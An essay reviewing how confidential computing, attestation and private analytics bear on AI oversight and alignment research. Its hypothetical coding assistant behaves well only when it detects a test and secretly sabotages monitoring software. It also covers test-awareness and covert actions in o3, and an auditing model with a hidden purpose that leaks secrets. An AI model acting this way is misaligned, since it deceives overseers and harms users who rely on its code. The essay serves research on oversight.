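Logging could be made mandatory by having the approved program refuse to act until an outside server has stored a signed record of what it is about to do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that the signature should come from attested hardware because otherwise whoever controls the host could rewrite the history. *VET Your Agent* (2025) includes a prototype that lets people inspect a verified record of a trading agent's decisions. A log can give the keyholders a reason to stop the program, but it can't stop the program by itself.

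| Measure | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop rule | Built for Spore.fun, but based on market value |
| Timed release of credentials | Built for tee_hee_he |
| Daily permission to continue | An idea, with no known example among these agents |
| Control shared among several keyholders | On offer, according to a developer |
| Signing service with spending limits | On offer |
| Human approval of unplanned signatures | Tested by Sambrook and Sovio |
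| Owner's power to freeze an agent | Specified in *AESP* |
| Human veto over unusual or risky actions | Suggested to Hu and colleagues in an interview |
| Verifiable log | Prototype in *VET Your Agent* |

All of these measures depend on the developer, who can leave them out if he or she wants an unstoppable agent. Hosts could make them compulsory by checking an agent's attestation before running it and refusing any program without an approved stop rule. A commercial cloud could adopt such a policy, and a government could require it. To do the same, networks that let anyone run anything would have to give up the openness that attracts their users.

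## What do they contribute to alignment research?

A stop rule limits what a misaligned agent can do but doesn't change its goals. Alignment researchers study how to train a model to have the intended goals and how to tell whether the training worked. Confidential computing doesn't solve either problem, though it may help the researchers who are working on them.

### A misaligned model that passes every check

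A coding assistant could learn during training to behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test. In real projects, it could sometimes leave a security hole in software that will later monitor other AI systems, without its developer knowing. This could happen even if the assistant runs in a flawless TEE, its hash matches the one in the public log, only the user can read the prompts, and nobody can copy the weights.

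Attestation shows that an answer y is f_W(x), the output of weights W for prompt x. Alignment depends on what the same weights will do with prompts nobody has tried yet, and a hash of the weights contains no information about that. Privacy could also delay the discovery of misalignment. If a model sabotages code by inserting a vulnerability, only its users see the code, and they may not notice.

Once somebody has found the fault by other means, attestation can show which servers still run the faulty weights. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2025), who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, suggests training a model in a TEE and attaching a signed certificate of the datasets to the trained model, much as AICert does. Investigators of the coding assistant would then know which data to search for the cause, but not what the model had learned from it. Bursell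 claims that attestation provides confidentiality, integrity and provenance, but makes no claim about how a model will behave.

The essay *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a design in which a language model inside a TEE answers agreed questions about private data. Attestation can show that the right model is running, but whether the model does what people expect is, in the essay's words, "an alignment-style problem".

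So these technologies can contribute to alignment only indirectly, by helping people to study models, train them or agree on how to handle them.

### Access to a closed model's internals

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. For the coding assistant, they might look for an internal signal that appears when the model recognises a test. This work requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that most outside evaluations today typically rely on black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. According to NDIF, an American project that hosts large models for researchers, most interpretability research uses models far less capable than the leading ones.

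Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives evidence that outputs alone can mislead. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found a related problem in Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time.

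Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in better access. Still, the o3 experiment changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment shows that access to a model's reasoning matters, but Apollo got that access by working with the developer and did not need a TEE.

TEEs could extend such access to researchers whom developers trust less. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators signals from inside a model without revealing its weights, and would control which results leave the TEE. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

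*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an early test by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode and extracted its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform. The test shows that vllm-lens can work in a TEE on a very large model, but not that a company with secret weights would allow its use.

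A developer could also offer this access without a TEE. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight, software that lets researchers read and change the internals of a model on someone else's server without holding the weights. A developer could run something similar on its own machines and limit what data researchers receive. With or without a TEE, it would have to stop activations from revealing the weights.

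The TEE mainly adds protection for the researcher. She can check that she is studying the right model, and she can hide her methods from its developer. Secrecy could matter for alignment because it would keep a probe useful for longer. A developer who knows exactly which signal the probe reads might train the model until the signal disappears while the bad behaviour remains.

Bluemke and colleagues also suggest using these technologies to require several parties to approve each research project on an especially sensitive model. This could prevent misuse of a dangerous model, but it would make exploratory work even slower.

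### Studying real conversations in aggregate

A model may behave differently with real users than in tests, so alignment researchers would like to study real conversations. Reading them would invade users' privacy. *Clio* (2024) presented Anthropic's solution, which uses language models to summarize conversations for analysts who don't read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of attacks on Clio, describes how it works:

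1. A language model extracts a short description from each conversation, usually of what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. A second model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and Clio groups similar ones into clusters. It discards small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A third model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
4. A fourth model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

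Researchers have since applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude. Alignment researchers can use such a study to find situations their tests leave out. For instance, if many users ask for advice on medication and no test covers it, the researchers can add one.

Clio is much less suited to finding rare misbehaviour. If the coding assistant sabotaged one conversation in 100,000, there would be 40 cases in four million, and a threshold of 50 would remove them even if Clio put them all in one cluster. Clio probably wouldn't group them together, because the users had asked for ordinary code. An analyst could have Clio describe the assistant's behaviour instead of the users' requests, but the summarizing model would have to detect the security holes.

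Clio's privacy also depends on language models following their instructions. *CLIOPATRA* investigates how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's published insights. *Urania* (2025) replaces these informal protections with differential privacy. It turns queries into keywords, adds noise when grouping and counting them, and publishes only keywords that are common enough. The privacy guarantee holds even if the language models make mistakes.

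The noise makes small groups of conversations harder to study, and the most worrying behaviour may appear in only a handful of conversations. Suppose a system counts conversations on each topic, and each conversation can change only one count, by at most one. At ε = 0.5, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. That makes no practical difference to a topic with 40,000 conversations, but a topic with four might appear to have one or seven.

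Neither method stops the provider from holding the original conversations. The prototype for *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* shows how a TEE could prevent this. In its example, a user uploads chat messages to the TEE, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations are about work. The TEE releases only the totals. With enough users, a company could learn about its model's behaviour without receiving readable messages, though it would have to know in advance what to ask.

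### Training on private preferences

Developers also use people's judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers a is

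P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

The human preference comparisons used to train models can be very personal. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer with Parkinson's disease who asks about changing medication. Hiding which answer the engineer preferred wouldn't help much if the model could later repeat the question. The paper's method therefore protects the whole record (the question, both answers and the choice), while much earlier work protected only the choice.

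*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method for aligning language models through reinforcement learning with differential privacy. The method adds noise during fine-tuning on examples, reward model training and reinforcement learning. Each person's data is used in only one of these three stages, so privacy losses don't accumulate across them. The limit on privacy loss is called ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 models to finish film reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with a program that recognises sentiment.

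| Model | Before training | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.30 | 1.47 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.10 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 2.39 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.24 | 0.71 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |

At ε = 4 and above, the private models came fairly close to the non-private models. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models usually offer a better trade-off, but at ε = 1 the largest model did worst. The task was also much simpler than alignment, since a positive film review is easy to recognise. No person judged the answers.

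Results are weaker when the guarantee covers everything one person has contributed instead of a single record. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) tested several such methods on summarizing online posts. With every method, preference training at ε = 3 made the model worse, as its summaries won fewer than half of their comparisons with those it produced before that training. All the methods did better at ε = 8.

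But ε = 8 is a weak guarantee. It lets one person's data multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e⁸, or nearly 3,000. At ε = 4 the limit is about 55, and at ε = 3 it is about 20. These are worst cases, and real leaks may be much smaller, but the settings that preserve most of the benefit of training guarantee contributors little privacy.

Cho and Sun try to get more from the same privacy budget by adding noise only when they train the reward model. The language model is never trained on the private records. It writes several answers, and the private reward model selects the best. This selection uses no more of the privacy budget. The noise can't damage the language model's writing, though it can lead to a poor choice among the answers. Using Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, and a public preference dataset from Anthropic, they report better results than earlier private methods at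 every privacy level they tested.

Such methods could bring in preferences from people who would otherwise refuse to share them, such as patients or users of therapy apps. That would make the preference data more representative, which could help alignment. It would not help with the coding assistant, since users would probably prefer its sabotaged code to an honest but less polished version. The measures of success are also narrow. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025), which tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, measures alignment by the average score from another reward model. A model can score well on this measure by producing answers that look good.

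### Promises that others can check

Companies might take more care over alignment if each could check that its rivals were doing the same. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* gives the example of asking a lab whether it trains on its model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Such training could teach a model to hide its reasons. The check would resemble an attestable audit, except that a language model inside the TEE would read the lab's training records. The lab and the auditor would first sign a plan that fixes the auditing model's instructions and the permitted output, which could be just yes or no.

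At one bit a week, the auditor would receive 52 bits a year, far too little to reconstruct any training code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a similar use of language models in TEEs. A language model can make judgements that are hard to express as the exact formulas that conventional cryptographic protocols require.

A program in a TEE can also erase the key to a rival's research plan after analyzing it, whereas a human inspector can't prove that she has forgotten what she read. The program can create a key, decrypt the plan, compute the answer to the agreed question and then erase the key. Attestation shows that the approved program had no instruction to save anything but the answer. The host may keep the encrypted plan, but can't read it unless someone extracted the key while the program was running or later breaks the encryption. Two labs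 could use this method to compare safety findings and learn only whether they had seen the same problem.

The evidence for this kind of exchange is limited. The prototype runs example plans in a real TEE, but anyone can sign in to the public demonstration as either party and see both sides' data. Nobody has yet tested the prototype against an opponent who wants to cheat.

A lab could also feed the TEE false records, as a reader objected in a comment on *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*. Attestation doesn't prevent this because it verifies how the records are processed, not whether they are true. A correct answer about one training run also doesn't rule out a second run elsewhere. The essay's solution is for a human auditor to get broad access to the lab, set up the checks and return periodically to confirm that they still cover the real work.

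The language model in the TEE can be the weak point, because both sides can study a copy of an open model and practise tricking it. The essay suggests approving several models and choosing one at random for each check. A trick that works on only one of five models would then have a 20% chance of succeeding, and a failed attempt might be visible.

Another comment describes an auditing model with a hidden purpose. It could raise a false alarm whenever it found the lab using a certain secret technique, so that its permitted yes-or-no answer revealed the secret. The TEE would attest this model correctly, just as it did the coding assistant. The comment proposes using five models from auditors in five countries and requiring three to agree before anything is released. This limits the damage from one bad model, provided the others don't share its fault.

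AI systems might use the same methods to make promises of their own. Allison Duettmann, who has surveyed cryptographic ideas for AI safety, notes that people cooperate partly because they are bad at faking their motives, while AI systems can already deceive. She suggests combining AI systems with parts that anyone can verify on a public blockchain, though she doubts that a blockchain could run any substantial AI model.

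The verifiable part can enforce only narrow commitments, such as a spending limit. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule to ensure that an agent negotiates honestly.

### What these methods cost researchers

McCann-Sayles and Verma report how much a TEE slows interpretability work. They give some percentages for GLM-5.1, but the times below appear to come from a different model.

| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
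|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recordings off, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recordings off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Serving software normally records once the many small tasks that the CPU sends to the GPU, then replays them together for each token. The research tool vllm-lens can't copy activations during a replay, so it turns the recordings off. This makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without a TEE, and confidential mode adds another 38%. Most of the delay therefore comes from vllm-lens, and a better tool could keep the recordings for layers that nobody is studying.

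Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't measure what researchers lose when a TEE disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters. They name interpretability as a possible use of confidential computing but leave it out of their paper's scope. Pour Demain's test suggests that researchers can lose little in planned experiments, since tools inside the approved program still work. They probably lose more when something unexpected happens and they want to pause the model and inspect it. They would have to add a new tool, get the changed program approved and hope that the problem occurred again.

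The transcripts that investigators used to study the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own evaluation, so customer privacy didn't restrict access to them. If a similar failure began in a private customer service, investigators might have only an alert with a category and a severity. This concern is plausible but rests on argument rather than measurement. A customer could reduce the problem by agreeing to share transcripts after an incident.

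It is hard to tell whether building enclaves takes money and staff away from alignment research. Many security engineers wouldn't switch to alignment, and companies may pay for enclaves out of budgets that would never have gone to it. The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, worries about a conflict between security and evaluation. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that companies not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

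### Is any of this alignment work?

Bursell presents attestation as a security technology. Duettmann includes cryptography among the possible tools for AI safety and thinks some new privacy methods may make AI safer in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities, but notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has implemented. None of them claims that attestation would reveal the coding assistant's goals. They disagree mostly about whether "safety" includes security and oversight or only the model's behaviour.

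Gloria Z offers a reason to use the broader meaning. A robot with soft edges and limited strength is unlikely to injure anyone, even if its safety training fails. Similarly, hardware that runs only approved software could reduce the harm from a misaligned model without making the model better aligned.

Whether outside researchers need privacy technology is an empirical question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations of closed models work only if both sides can keep their secrets. But McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers already give extra access to a few trusted organisations, including government institutes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours placing assessors inside companies, where they can also examine internal systems and practices that a sealed test of one model would miss.

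"Necessary" therefore seems too strong for a government institute or an evaluator that a developer already trusts, but it is more plausible for a university laboratory that the developer barely knows. Even there, the lack of privacy technology isn't the only obstacle. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little model access, information and time. Apollo Research wants outsiders to get the same access as a company's own evaluators unless the company can justify less. A TEE could make companies more willing to accept that, but it wouldn't give outsiders more time.
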